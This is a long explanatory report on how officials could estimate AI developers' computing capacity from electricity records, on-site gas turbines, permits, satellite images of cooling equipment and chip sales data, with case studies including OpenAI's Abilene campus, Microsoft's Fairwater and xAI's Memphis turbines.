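An old ratio understates computing capacity because newer chips do more computing with the same electricity. From 2023 to 2025, OpenAI's power grew about tenfold and its computing capacity about seventeenfold. An analyst still using the 2023 ratio would have converted 1.9 GW into 980,000 H100-equivalents, 44 percent below Epoch AI's figure. If efficiency has kept improving by a factor of 1.34 a year, the ratio in December 2026 is about 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, and a gigawatt supports 1.2 million H100-equivalents, compared with 920,000 under the 2025 ratio. A recent ratio would overstate the capacity of a building full of 2023 chips, so the ratio has to match the age of the equipment in the building.

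At the 2025 ratio, the 140 MW site has about 128,000 H100-equivalents if OpenAI's gigawatts include cooling, and about 92,000 if they cover IT power alone. Epoch AI's announcement describes the gigawatts only as electrical power. The chip-by-chip calculation above gave 114,000, between the two. Uncertainty in the chip mix widens the range to 66,000 to 161,000. An official who converted the original request of 280 MW would have estimated 257,000.

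Electricity records also do not show how well the chips are being used. The Congressional Research Service cites a test in which a computer with eight advanced chips trained a large model for eight hours. The chips were busy 93 percent of the time on average, and the median power draw was 7.92 kilowatts, or about one kilowatt per chip. A computer drawing nearly full power could still be running at the 15 to 35 percent of peak speed that Denain and Wu assume for pre-training.

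### Electricity generated on site

All of this works only if the electricity passes through the utility's meter, and many new Texas data centers will instead generate power on site. In November 2026 VoltaGrid, a power company, received a permit for 620 gas engines with a combined capacity of 2,582 MW. They will supply Stargate Frontier, a campus that Vantage Data Centers is building for OpenAI, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*. Cleanview, which tracks such projects, counts about 26 GW of permitted on-site gas generation for data centers in Texas.

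An official who looked only at utility records for Stargate Frontier might see a small customer or none at all. The site's engines could power up to 2.4 million H100-equivalents at the 2025 ratio, more than Epoch AI's estimate for all the computing OpenAI was using at the end of that year. That figure is an upper limit, because operators install spare engines and may bring the site up in stages. The permit replaced an earlier one for 709 MW that covered less than half of what the campus needs, so the campus needs at least 1.4 GW. That puts the finished campus between 1.3 and 2.4 million H100-equivalents.

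The 26 GW is also only permitted capacity, and some of the plants may never run. A speculative request makes an AI company look larger than it is, and on-site power makes it look smaller, but an official cannot assume that the two errors cancel out at any one site.

How much of a site's electricity use is hidden depends on how the site gets its power. A site with no grid power has no reason to file an interconnection request, so it will not appear in the queue. A site that shares a connection with an existing power plant is easier to track. ERCOT is building a control-room system to cut off such users in an emergency, and it was due to start receiving measurements of their load by the end of 2026. For off-grid sites that burn gas, officials can use the supplier's records of how much gas it delivered. An engineer who knows the efficiency of the engines can estimate the electricity generated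 from that gas with an error of perhaps a few percent. Air permits for the turbines and engines show their capacity but not their output.

### Other users with a constant load

A data center that trains AI models uses a lot of electricity at all hours, but so do several other kinds of business. In Butler's figures for Texas in February 2025, data centers made up about 8 percent of the observed demand that ERCOT could assign to a type of user. They used 1,400 MW, compared with 6,800 MW for oil and gas operations, 6,200 MW for other large industry, 3,700 MW for cryptocurrency mines and 30 MW for hydrogen production. Another 24,000 MW belonged to municipal and cooperative systems, where ERCOT listed the type of user as unknown.

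Data centers have grown since, and cryptocurrency mines remain the hardest case, because a miner could replace its machines with AI chips, draw the same power, and see its monthly bill barely change. Miners are still requesting more power. In December 2025 they made up 8.8 percent of the Texas queue for large loads, or about 20 GW, and projects that combined mining with a data center made up another 1.2 percent (Wang, 2025, *Texas large load requests up 270% in 2025 on data center growth*).

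Cryptocurrency miners can stop at any moment without losing work, and they tend to do so when electricity becomes expensive. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, classes them as large flexible loads and forecasts their demand with a separate machine learning model. A developer with billions of dollars in AI chips has much less reason to switch off when prices spike. A site that keeps running through several price spikes is therefore less likely to be a mine, though a mine with a cheap long-term contract might do the same.

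Aluminum smelters and chemical plants are easier to rule out. A smelter can draw hundreds of megawatts around the clock, but only a handful still operate in the United States, and their locations are well known in the industry. Chemical plants are far more numerous, but they have tanks, pipes and deliveries of raw material that a data center lacks. AI data centers are most often confused with other data centers, because ordinary cloud computing also produces a fairly steady load. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2024 estimate that AI used only 10 to 20 percent of data center electricity. The share must be higher now, but a data center found in electricity records may still not be an AI cluster.

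Size helps to narrow the list of possible AI sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments could enforce international limits on AI computing, puts the load of 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 megawatts. It cites an estimate, with 70 percent confidence, that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide exceed that size. An agency could investigate the American ones individually. At 100 H100-equivalents, the load is about 100 kilowatts and the estimated number of data centers rises to between 10,000 and 30,000. A site of that size also resembles millions of ordinary commercial customers. The study concludes that hidden sites become much harder to find somewhere below 10,000 H100-equivalents.

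The study assumes a government is looking for undeclared sites. At home, an official usually starts with a customer's name and address, and can ask the utility what it believes the customer does. Look-alikes are therefore a problem mostly when a landlord or shell company holds the account. If the utility has second-by-second readings, these can further help tell the sites apart.

### The Urals power grid

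In the late 1950s the CIA had to do the same work without names, meters or permits to find out how much enriched uranium the Soviet Union was producing. The Soviet plants used gaseous diffusion, which separates uranium isotopes by pumping a gas through a long series of membranes and needs enormous amounts of electricity. Output was directly proportional to power consumption, so a good estimate of the power would give a good estimate of the uranium.

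*The Decryption of a Picture*, published by Lowenhaupt in a classified CIA journal in 1967, describes how his colleague Charles Reeves analysed a photograph of the control room for the electricity network of the Urals. Reeves, who had once worked for the Boston Edison power company, found the photograph in the Soviet magazine Ogonëk in August 1958. It showed a wall diagram of power plants, transmission lines and substations. Soviet censors had taped over the names and meters. Reeves identified one station by its pattern of transmission lines, which he recognised from a Soviet trade journal, and worked outward from there. The work took about five months and drew on 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war, and photographs taken from balloons.

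By April 1959 he put the supply to the enrichment plant at Verkh Neyvinsk at 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15 percent, about half of what the American plant at Oak Ridge consumed. He put the supply to the plutonium reactor at Kyshtym at 150 MW, plus or minus 30 percent. A U-2 spy plane photographed Verkh Neyvinsk that July, and the CIA concluded from the pictures that his estimate for the plant was about 10 percent too high. This check also relied on photographs, because no one outside the Soviet Union had the plant's meter readings, and Lowenhaupt was describing a success in which he had taken part. Even so, that accuracy is remarkable for an estimate made from a censored magazine picture.

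Reeves had three advantages that an official studying AI lacks. First, the plant was very large compared with its surroundings. A 1961 CIA report put the generating capacity available in the Urals at about 6,500 MW, so one plant was using roughly 15 percent of it. Second, the plant had one purpose and presumably ran steadily. Third, the United States operated plants of the same type, so analysts could compare Soviet power use with a known output. The amount of uranium produced per unit of power also did not improve by a third every year, as computing speed per unit of power does.

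The method worked less well where the analysts did not already know what a site was for. They could see that up to 100 MW was going to a complex near Nizhnyaya Tura, in a closed area north of the enrichment plant, but they could not tell from the electricity what the complex did. The U-2 flight of July 1959 also photographed the complex, which turned out to be a site where the Soviet Union built and stored nuclear weapons.

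## Checking permits against what was built

An official studying domestic AI can compare documents with images, as the CIA did in the Urals. The official has much better documents than the CIA had, because a company has to tell local and state offices what it intends to build. Permits describe the plan, and satellite and aerial images show what the company built.

### What the filings contain

Air permits usually hold the most detail, including a list of the site's backup generators. If those generators can run the whole site through a power cut, their combined capacity is close to the site's peak demand. Epoch AI checks this figure against other evidence because some operators install much less backup, which is becoming more common at the largest AI sites. A training run can stop in a power cut and resume from a saved copy, so a developer has less reason than a hospital to pay for full backup.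 An official who relied on the generators alone would underestimate the peak demand of such a site.

A company that burns gas to power its chips also needs an air permit for the turbines. Crusoe, which builds OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, applied to build a 360-megawatt (MW) gas plant there five months before the announcement of Stargate, OpenAI's data center programme, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. The state approved the application six days later. A government could have learned of the site early from the permit, but not its full size, because the campus also draws on the Texas grid and needs roughly 1,180 MW at full capacity, more than three times what the plant can supply.

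Air permits also cover cooling towers, which remove heat by evaporating water. The droplets that escape carry dissolved minerals, which regulators count as particle pollution. The draft air permit that Epoch AI used for *Google Omaha*, its entry on a data center in Nebraska, therefore includes details of the towers.

Water permits can indicate heat more directly. Evaporating a litre of water carries away about 2.4 megajoules, so an official could estimate a site's heat from the volume of water it uses. A site that shed 100 MW entirely by evaporation would use around 3.6 million litres a day. The calculation fails where the water circulates in a sealed loop. According to Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft’s Global AI Infrastructure*, Microsoft fills the loop at its Fairwater campus in Wisconsin once, during construction, and more than 90 percent of the site's capacity needs no further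 water. A water permit for Fairwater would therefore give almost no idea of its size.

Building permits and related state filings are most useful for dating construction. At Abilene, a filing with the Texas licensing department listed December 24, 2025, as the expected completion date for four data halls and an office in the second building. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* uses that as the building's opening date because satellite images taken before and after it are consistent with it.

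Tax agreements can also help an official estimate a data center's size, because a company that wants a tax abatement generally has to promise a county a minimum investment by certain dates. Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt (GW) of IT power, of which $26 billion pays for servers and networking and $12 billion for the building, land and utilities. A promise to invest $3.8 billion therefore suggests about 100 MW if it includes the computers and about 320 MW if it covers only the building, land and utilities, so the official has to check how the agreement defines the investment.

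Regulators can hold useful documents about a site even when there is no permit application. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents residents opposed to xAI's gas turbines in Memphis, Tennessee, requested public records about the company's second site there. It received the air pollution modelling plan that xAI's consultants had sent to regulators, but the records contained no permit application for the site (Southern Environmental Law Center, 2025).

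### From cooling equipment to IT power

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so a data center's cooling capacity has to be roughly proportional to the power its computers draw. Epoch AI uses this to estimate IT power from overhead images of the cooling equipment.

The analyst first confirms that the building is a data center. A data center has rectangular units with fans on the roof or beside the walls, rows of backup generators alongside, and a substation nearby. A building of the same size with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellite have ten-metre pixels, which are enough to show when a company cleared the land. Identifying equipment takes pixels of 50 centimetres or less, and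 counting the small fans on a chiller takes about 30 centimetres. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre.

The analyst then works out which kind of cooling it is. Air-cooled chillers are long boxes with many small fans, and the ones at Abilene have 24 each. Cooling towers have a few fans several metres across. Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted a separate statistical model to each kind, which predicts a unit's capacity from features such as the number and diameter of its fans and the floor space it takes up. Two formulas convert the result into power:

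IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Cooling capacity has to be somewhat larger than IT power because the equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. The cooling overhead accounts for this difference. Suppose an image of the invented 140 MW site shows 55 chillers, the model's estimate is 2 MW of cooling capacity per chiller, and the cooling overhead is 1.1. Total cooling capacity is then 110 MW. Dividing by the overhead gives 100 MW of IT power, and multiplying that by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives the site's total of 140 MW.

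Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a unit's true capacity can be half or twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. Errors have been smaller in practice. Where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, such as one derived from the number of chips, the model's output was between 77 and 118 percent of it. Epoch AI estimates that 80 percent of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For the 100 MW site, that means between 71 and 140 MW, with a one in five chance that the true value is outside that range. The factor of 1.4 is safer to use than the 77 to 118 percent range, because Epoch AI tuned the model on the same reference data that produced that range.

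The result is also a capacity, and the site may be using less than that. According to Epoch AI, the data centers it tracks typically draw 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average.

### Abilene and Omaha

Epoch AI had six sources for the total facility power of each of Abilene's eight buildings, some of them reports of power capacity and others based on the cooling and chip models. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most consistent. Over the whole campus, the lowest figure would give 1.1 GW and the highest 1.5 GW.

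A later statement by Clay Magouyrk of Oracle, which owns the chips at Abilene, supports the choice. He told investors on September 10, 2026, that Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings, with a combined 618 MW. That is 103 MW per building, the same IT power that Crusoe had reported earlier. Multiplying 103 MW by a plausible peak PUE of 1.43 gives 147 MW. However, Oracle may have been repeating Crusoe's design figure, and neither company was quoting a meter reading.

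At Abilene, dates have been harder to get right than sizes. On March 24, 2026, Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete from above, although fewer cars were parked outside them than outside the first two. Epoch AI had counted both as running from April 1. On April 22, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, which could only mean Buildings 1 and 2, and Epoch AI moved the date for Buildings 3 and 4 to late May, according to its *Changelog*. For about seven weeks, an official relying on images would have credited OpenAI with twice the computing power it had at the site, because the cooling units and roof look the same from above whether or not the racks inside are full.

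Epoch AI tested the cooling model against a permit at Omaha. An image of one building shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model estimates their total capacity at 210.5 MW. The permit lists a flow of 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By the industry's rule of thumb, three gallons per minute carries one cooling tower ton, or 4,396 watts, of heat. The permitted flow therefore corresponds to 211.7 MW, less than 1 percent above the model's estimate.

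This tests only cooling capacity, and estimating IT power from it is much less certain. With the peak PUE of 1.2 that Epoch AI assumes for Google, the formula gives at least 175 MW of IT power for 210.5 MW of cooling. Epoch AI's current entry for Omaha lists only 79 MW per building. Spare towers or towers that serve more than one building could explain the gap, but an official relying only on the towers would have overestimated the IT power by a factor of two or more. The permit would not have helped, because it describes the same towers.

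### The wrong kind of cooling at Fairwater

Epoch AI's largest published error came from mistaking the large fans outside a building at Fairwater for cooling towers. In its initial analysis, the cooling tower model gave an estimate of 1.5 GW, which Epoch AI considered unrealistic for a building of that size. It later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. Its *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, updated in July 2026, lists the first building at 369 MW of IT power, so the initial estimate was three to four times too high.

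The mistake was easy to make because Fairwater's 172 fans, each twenty feet (about six metres) across, are slightly larger than the ones at Omaha. But an evaporative tower removes far more heat per fan than a machine that blows air over dry metal fins. Each Omaha fan accounts for about 15 MW of cooling capacity, while each Fairwater fan handles little more than 2 MW if all 172 serve the first building.

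Checking the estimate against the grid operator's forecast could have reinforced the error. MISO, which runs the grid across much of the Midwest, was planning for 1,480 MW of Microsoft load in 2026 in Mount Pleasant, the village where Fairwater stands. That forecast covered everything Microsoft planned there, but it almost equaled the mistaken estimate for the single building, so an official might have taken it as confirmation. Epoch AI caught the error by comparing the estimate with the size of the building, a crude test, but one that does not depend on anyone's plans. The equipment schedule in the building permit file, where the local office keeps one, would show the type of cooling.

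### xAI's turbines in Memphis

In Memphis, permit records at first omitted xAI's gas turbines because the company had not applied for permits. xAI announced its Colossus data center there in June 2024 and soon began installing turbines. At least 16 were in place by June 12, with a capacity of 105 MW, according to Pallone (2026), a letter to Elon Musk from Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee. On August 1 the Southern Environmental Law Center asked the Shelby County Health Department for any permits covering the site. The department found none and held that temporary turbines did not need one. In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit to run 15 turbines.

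On March 31, 2025, an aircraft flying for the Southern Environmental Law Center photographed 35 turbines at xAI's Memphis site. When the group published the pictures in April, the mayor of Memphis said only 15 were running. A second flight with a thermal camera found more than 30 giving off heat, according to the group's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. The group is xAI's opponent in the dispute, but anyone can count the turbines in the photographs, and the Federation of American Scientists also gives the number as 35.

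On June 17 the group gave notice that it planned to sue on behalf of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation. A satellite image from July 1 still showed at least 24 turbines, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025), and the next day the health department issued a permit for 15. xAI eventually removed 20, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*, and an image from October 19, 2025, shows 12. In December the local air pollution board dismissed an appeal against the permit as moot, so it never decided whether xAI had broken the law by running the other turbines.

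Published accounts disagree on some of these dates. The Federation of American Scientists dates the offer of a permit for 15 turbines to 2024, before xAI had applied for one. Pallone says the number rose to 35 between June 2025 and March 2026, by which time most of them had gone. The photograph of March 31, 2025, shows that the number had peaked by that day.

Turbine counts alone can also mislead. In June 2025 the NAACP said new satellite images showed that xAI had removed some smaller turbines and installed three larger ones, so capacity could hold steady while the number of turbines fell. The turbines still mattered for estimating the size of the cluster. In May 2025 the Memphis utility said it was supplying the site with 150 MW, about half of what Pilz and colleagues estimate the cluster needed that March, so the utility's meter alone would have made Colossus look about half its size.

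xAI then did the same thing on a larger scale in Southaven, Mississippi, to power its second Memphis data center, Colossus 2. A consultant told the state regulator on August 18, 2025, that the company planned 16 temporary turbines. Eighteen were on site by August 29, at least 27 by early January 2026, 57 by May 9 and 60 in June. These figures come from court exhibits in a lawsuit that the NAACP brought in April 2026, and the later ones are the company's own. In March the state had issued a permit for 41 turbines, but for a separate, permanent plant.

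The company says the temporary turbines can generate at least 1,445 MW. Sixteen turbines of the size on site in early 2026 would have supplied about 290 MW, so the consultant's letter understated the eventual plant by a factor of five. The company's figure is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate, made by other means, that Colossus 2 has 946 MW of IT power. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the site would need about 1,320 MW, which the turbines could supply with 9 percent to spare without any grid power.

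On October 30, 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss the lawsuit and rejected xAI's argument that turbines on trailers are "mobile sources" that need no permit, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). The court had not yet ruled on a request to shut the turbines down. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026) reports that the company said in August it would replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger, permitted plant, and that this could take at least a year. If other courts agree with the judge, operators will have to file for equipment like this, and permit records will become more complete. Until then, a missing air permit is weak evidence that a site has no turbines.

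### Plans that change and tenants without names

Most permits describe buildings that do not exist yet, and companies revise their plans. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 GW by late 2027 from four buildings of roughly a gigawatt each, and called the figure more speculative than its usual estimates. By May 2026 Microsoft was regrading the land for a different design, and Epoch AI now expects eleven buildings with 2.3 GW of IT power in 2028, or about 2.7 GW in total at a peak PUE of 1.2.

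Forecasts often rest on weaker evidence than a permit. Epoch AI projects that computing capacity at Omaha will rise from 199,000 H100-equivalents to 904,000 by the third quarter of 2028. All of the increase would come from two buildings whose sites were only cleared land in May 2026.

Company announcements tend to overstate progress. In April 2025 Khazna, a data center builder in the United Arab Emirates, reported that it had finished the steel structures at its site in Ajman. Satellite images from earlier that month show incomplete foundations, and the Federation of American Scientists judges that the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. It acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

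Even an accurate permit may not name the company that uses the chips. The health department issued the permit for the first Colossus site to CTC Property LLC, and an xAI affiliate called MZX Tech bought the land in Southaven. A search for "xAI" in either file could easily have found nothing. Data center developers also commonly ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements before discussing a project. In Memphis, officials negotiated in private for months before the public heard about Colossus.

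The name on a permit can stay the same while the tenant changes. OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but dropped the plan, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW site with the same builder, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. An official who relied on the original plan would have overestimated OpenAI's capacity by 900 MW. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user at Omaha but marks this as speculative.

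### Sites too small to find

In November 2026, Epoch AI's catalogue of AI data centers held 96 sites with 15.1 GW of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that these sites hold 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 78 percent, by comparing their capacity with its estimate of all the AI chips ever sold. Most of the sites are American, so coverage of the United States is probably better. The catalogue leaves out most data centers that opened before 2024, although these are not hidden, and many sites under 100 MW, which together have significant capacity.

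Some large sites are also hard to measure from above. Amazon's standard data center buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, but one building can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover these buildings. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space.

Whether a site can be found in the first place depends mostly on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit at about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, because of the cooling equipment. Cooling towers and large water-cooled plants make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. A 10 MW cluster fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and an array of cooling towers stands out beside a building that small, since only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of 18,500 square metres or less have one. At 1 MW the operator would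 use air-cooled chillers, which are also found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 100 kilowatts the cluster fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning units.

The evidence for 10 MW as the dividing line is thin. It comes from a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centers in satellite images. The program found every data center in his sample above 10 MW and missed all four below it, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample contained none between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

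A site that someone is trying to hide can be larger and still go undetected. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that no one can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can pick even very large data centers out of satellite images without already knowing where to look. Clymer's result is closer to recognising a data center at a known address than to finding one in a whole state.

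A cluster just under the 10 MW limit is still of interest. At the 15 to 35 percent of peak speed that Denain and Wu assume, 10,000 H100-equivalents would perform between 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. That is above the European Union's threshold for systemic risk but below the threshold in California and New York.

### What a subpoena can add

A government that can compel records is much better placed than Epoch AI to identify who uses a site. A lease names the tenant, and so does a cloud company's contract to supply that tenant. A landlord's promise of confidentiality is unlikely to block a valid subpoena, as the Alaskan utility found when it tried to protect its customers. Even without a subpoena, state officials can often learn more than Epoch AI because they can read their own agencies' permit files, including drafts and letters that are not online.

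A government that can compel disclosure can also remove most of the error in the cooling method. Mechanical drawings show the type and rating of each cooling unit, which would have prevented the mistake at Fairwater. Commissioning records show when each hall began to run, which could not be determined from the images of Abilene. With a list of the installed chips, an official would not need the cooling model.

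The EPA can clearly use its Section 114 power to ask how many gas turbines there are and when each one ran. Pallone's letter asked xAI for the same information by August 11, 2026, including each turbine's model and when and where it was online. xAI could ignore the letter because Pallone, as a member of the minority party, cannot issue a committee subpoena. The NAACP's lawsuit had already produced the number of turbines by date, which federal agencies could have demanded a year earlier. Whether an agency uses such a power depends on its politics as well as its statutes, and in June 2026 the Justice Department intervened on xAI's side.

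A subpoena helps less when plans change. A government can use one to obtain a company's internal schedule, which is better evidence than its press releases, but Microsoft redesigned Fairwater after construction had begun, and no document from 2025 would have shown the new design. A builder's records become reliable only as the building nears completion.

A subpoena helps least with small, hidden sites, because officials need a company or address to send it to. A concealed 5 MW cluster in an ordinary industrial building may have a permit that mentions nothing unusual. The chip vendor's invoices and shipping records, however, could give officials a name or address.

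## Counting chips from sales records

An AI chip usually passes through several companies between the factory and the data center, and each sale leaves an invoice. Nvidia often sells to a server maker such as Foxconn, Dell or Supermicro, which builds the chips into servers and sells those to a cloud company or an AI developer. Nvidia's order book records how many chips of each model it sold, when and at what price, but it may list the server maker as the customer. The server maker's invoice shows the next buyer, and its shipping papers show the delivery address.

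Importers have to declare the value, quantity and tariff category of servers to customs. AI servers fall under the same tariff categories as ordinary ones, but the declared price helps to identify them. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips, the generation Nvidia began selling in late 2024, cost between $2.6 million and $3.5 million, according to analysts' estimates that Epoch AI collected.

Export licenses come earlier than customs entries but are less reliable, much like interconnection requests. Licensing records that a House committee chair released in November 2026 showed that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11. None had shipped by then, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and Nvidia said it had since halted shipments of the H200, the main model.

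Outsiders see almost none of these records, so they rely on analysts' estimates and on what listed companies publish for investors, such as a vendor's revenue or a buyer's lease commitments and capital expenditure (spending on buildings and equipment).

### From revenue to chips

Nvidia reports its revenue from data center computing products every quarter. Epoch AI divides each quarter's revenue among chip models, using executives' comments to investors, and then divides each model's share by an estimated price. For the H100 and H200 in 2024, it assumes $25,000 to $32,000 per chip, so a billion dollars of revenue could represent 31,000 to 40,000 chips.

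Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and 3 million Blackwell chips, not counting sales to China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its total is only 2 percent too low, but it undercounts the newer Blackwell chips, each of which counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so its figure for computing capacity is about 7 percent below Huang's. That is still a good result for a method that relies on guessed prices.

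Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, but buys them from Broadcom, which arranges production. To count them, Epoch AI estimates how much of Broadcom's revenue comes from TPUs and what each one costs to make. For Amazon's Trainium chips, it relies mainly on a figure that Amazon disclosed. *AI Chip Sales* describes the Trainium estimates as Epoch AI's least confident.

### Assigning the chips to owners

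Nvidia's comments to investors are more useful than its annual report for finding out who bought its chips. For most of 2025, Nvidia said that large cloud companies provided about half of its data center revenue, and Epoch AI takes these to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. The annual report gives the revenue shares of Nvidia's largest direct customers but does not name them, and some are server makers.

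Epoch AI then uses analysts' estimates to divide the revenue among companies. Bloomberg's analysts estimated that Microsoft accounted for 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia chips in 2024 and Meta 224,000. After averaging such estimates and leaving out what Nvidia earns outside data centers, Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft accounted for 21 percent of data center revenue in 2024, Meta for 11 percent, and Amazon and Google for 8 percent each.

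Capital expenditure can be used to check these shares. If Meta's share had stayed at 11 percent in 2025, Nvidia would have received a smaller part of Meta's capital expenditure than the year before, even though that spending was growing rapidly, presumably because of AI. Epoch AI found this implausible and raised Meta's share to about 13 percent. Oracle rents its data centers, so nearly all of its capital expenditure pays for equipment. It spent about half as much as Meta in 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that it bought more than half as many Nvidia chips.

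The last step converts a share of revenue into a share of chips. The largest buyers pay less per chip, so they get more chips for the same money. If they make up a fraction *h* of the market and receive a discount *d*, their chip count is higher than their spending suggests by this factor:

factor = (1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

If *h* is 50 percent and *d* is between 5 and 10 percent, the correction factor is 1.03 to 1.06. Suppose Nvidia sells a million chips at an average price of $30,000, and one large buyer accounts for 21 percent of the revenue. Dividing that buyer's spending by the average price gives 210,000 chips, and the correction raises the estimate to between 216,000 and 222,000.

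Some smaller owners disclose more. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, told investors it had 250,000 chips at the end of 2024. In 2025 it published only its power capacity, which Epoch AI used to estimate its number of chips. At typical rental prices, that many chips would have earned about $4.93 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion that CoreWeave reported. For xAI, Epoch AI uses its own estimates of the two Colossus data centers.

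The five largest owners, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. That is about 14.3 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents. CoreWeave held another 0.85 million and xAI 0.55 million, which brings the capacity with a named owner to about 15.7 million, or 78 percent.

About a million of the remaining 4.5 million belong to Chinese companies, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts as a single group. The rest belong to dozens of smaller cloud companies, projects backed by foreign governments, and companies such as Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100-equivalents for AI training. An American official could ignore much of the remainder, but not the smaller American cloud companies, because developers can rent chips from them too.

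The 78 percent figure is more precise than the method justifies. No one outside the companies has matched individual chips to buyers, and the shares for the largest buyers are estimates by a few analysts, most of them made in 2024 or early 2025. An error in Microsoft's share would also distort the others, because Epoch AI adjusts the shares to fit Nvidia's statements about these buyers as a group.

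### Owners and users

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented chips to the cloud company rather than to the AI developer using them. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore barely appear in it, although they are two of the largest users in the world. Nvidia came close to naming one of them in its annual report, where it wrote that "one AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers, and OpenAI describes itself in almost the same words.

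In September 2026, Epoch AI published separate estimates of how much computing power AI developers use. They cover the five American developers that Epoch believes have the most, and include all the computing power each one uses for research, training and inference. SpaceXAI is the new name of xAI, which SpaceX has bought.

| Developer | Estimate for December 2025, H100-equivalents | 90 percent interval | Top of interval divided by bottom |
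|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 2.7 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 1.3 |

The five estimates add up to about 6.1 million chips, or 30 percent of all the AI chips sold. An official who treated the national stock of chips as the computing power of frontier developers would also count many chips used to recommend videos, run other companies' models or serve ordinary cloud customers.

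SpaceXAI's interval is the narrowest because it owns most of the chips it uses and SpaceX, now a listed company, has published their number. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a slightly higher estimate of 635,000 (interval 587,000 to 787,000) because some of the second phase of Colossus 2 may already have been running.

Epoch AI thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the gigawatts OpenAI disclosed refer to IT power, so 92,000 H100-equivalents is the better of the two figures that OpenAI's ratio gave for the 140 MW site. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million in the table. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when spending gives 506,000 and power gives 384,000. Neither figure is likely to include the chips Microsoft uses to sell access to OpenAI's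 models, which could raise the total by as much as a quarter.

The main source for Anthropic's capacity is a competitor, OpenAI, which told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. This may be because Anthropic's capacity grew mostly toward the end of the year, or because its chips are cheaper to rent, since many are Amazon's and Google's own designs. Amazon's campus in Indiana offers some independent support for OpenAI's figure. Epoch AI thinks the campus held about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, all or nearly all for Anthropic, which also rented many chips elsewhere.

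Chips can change users without being sold. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month. The invoices for those chips still trace back to xAI.

### The split inside Google and Meta

Epoch AI knows fairly well how many chips Google and Meta own. Its estimates of how many of those chips go to the companies' AI laboratories have the widest uncertainty intervals, because it mostly has to guess each laboratory's share.

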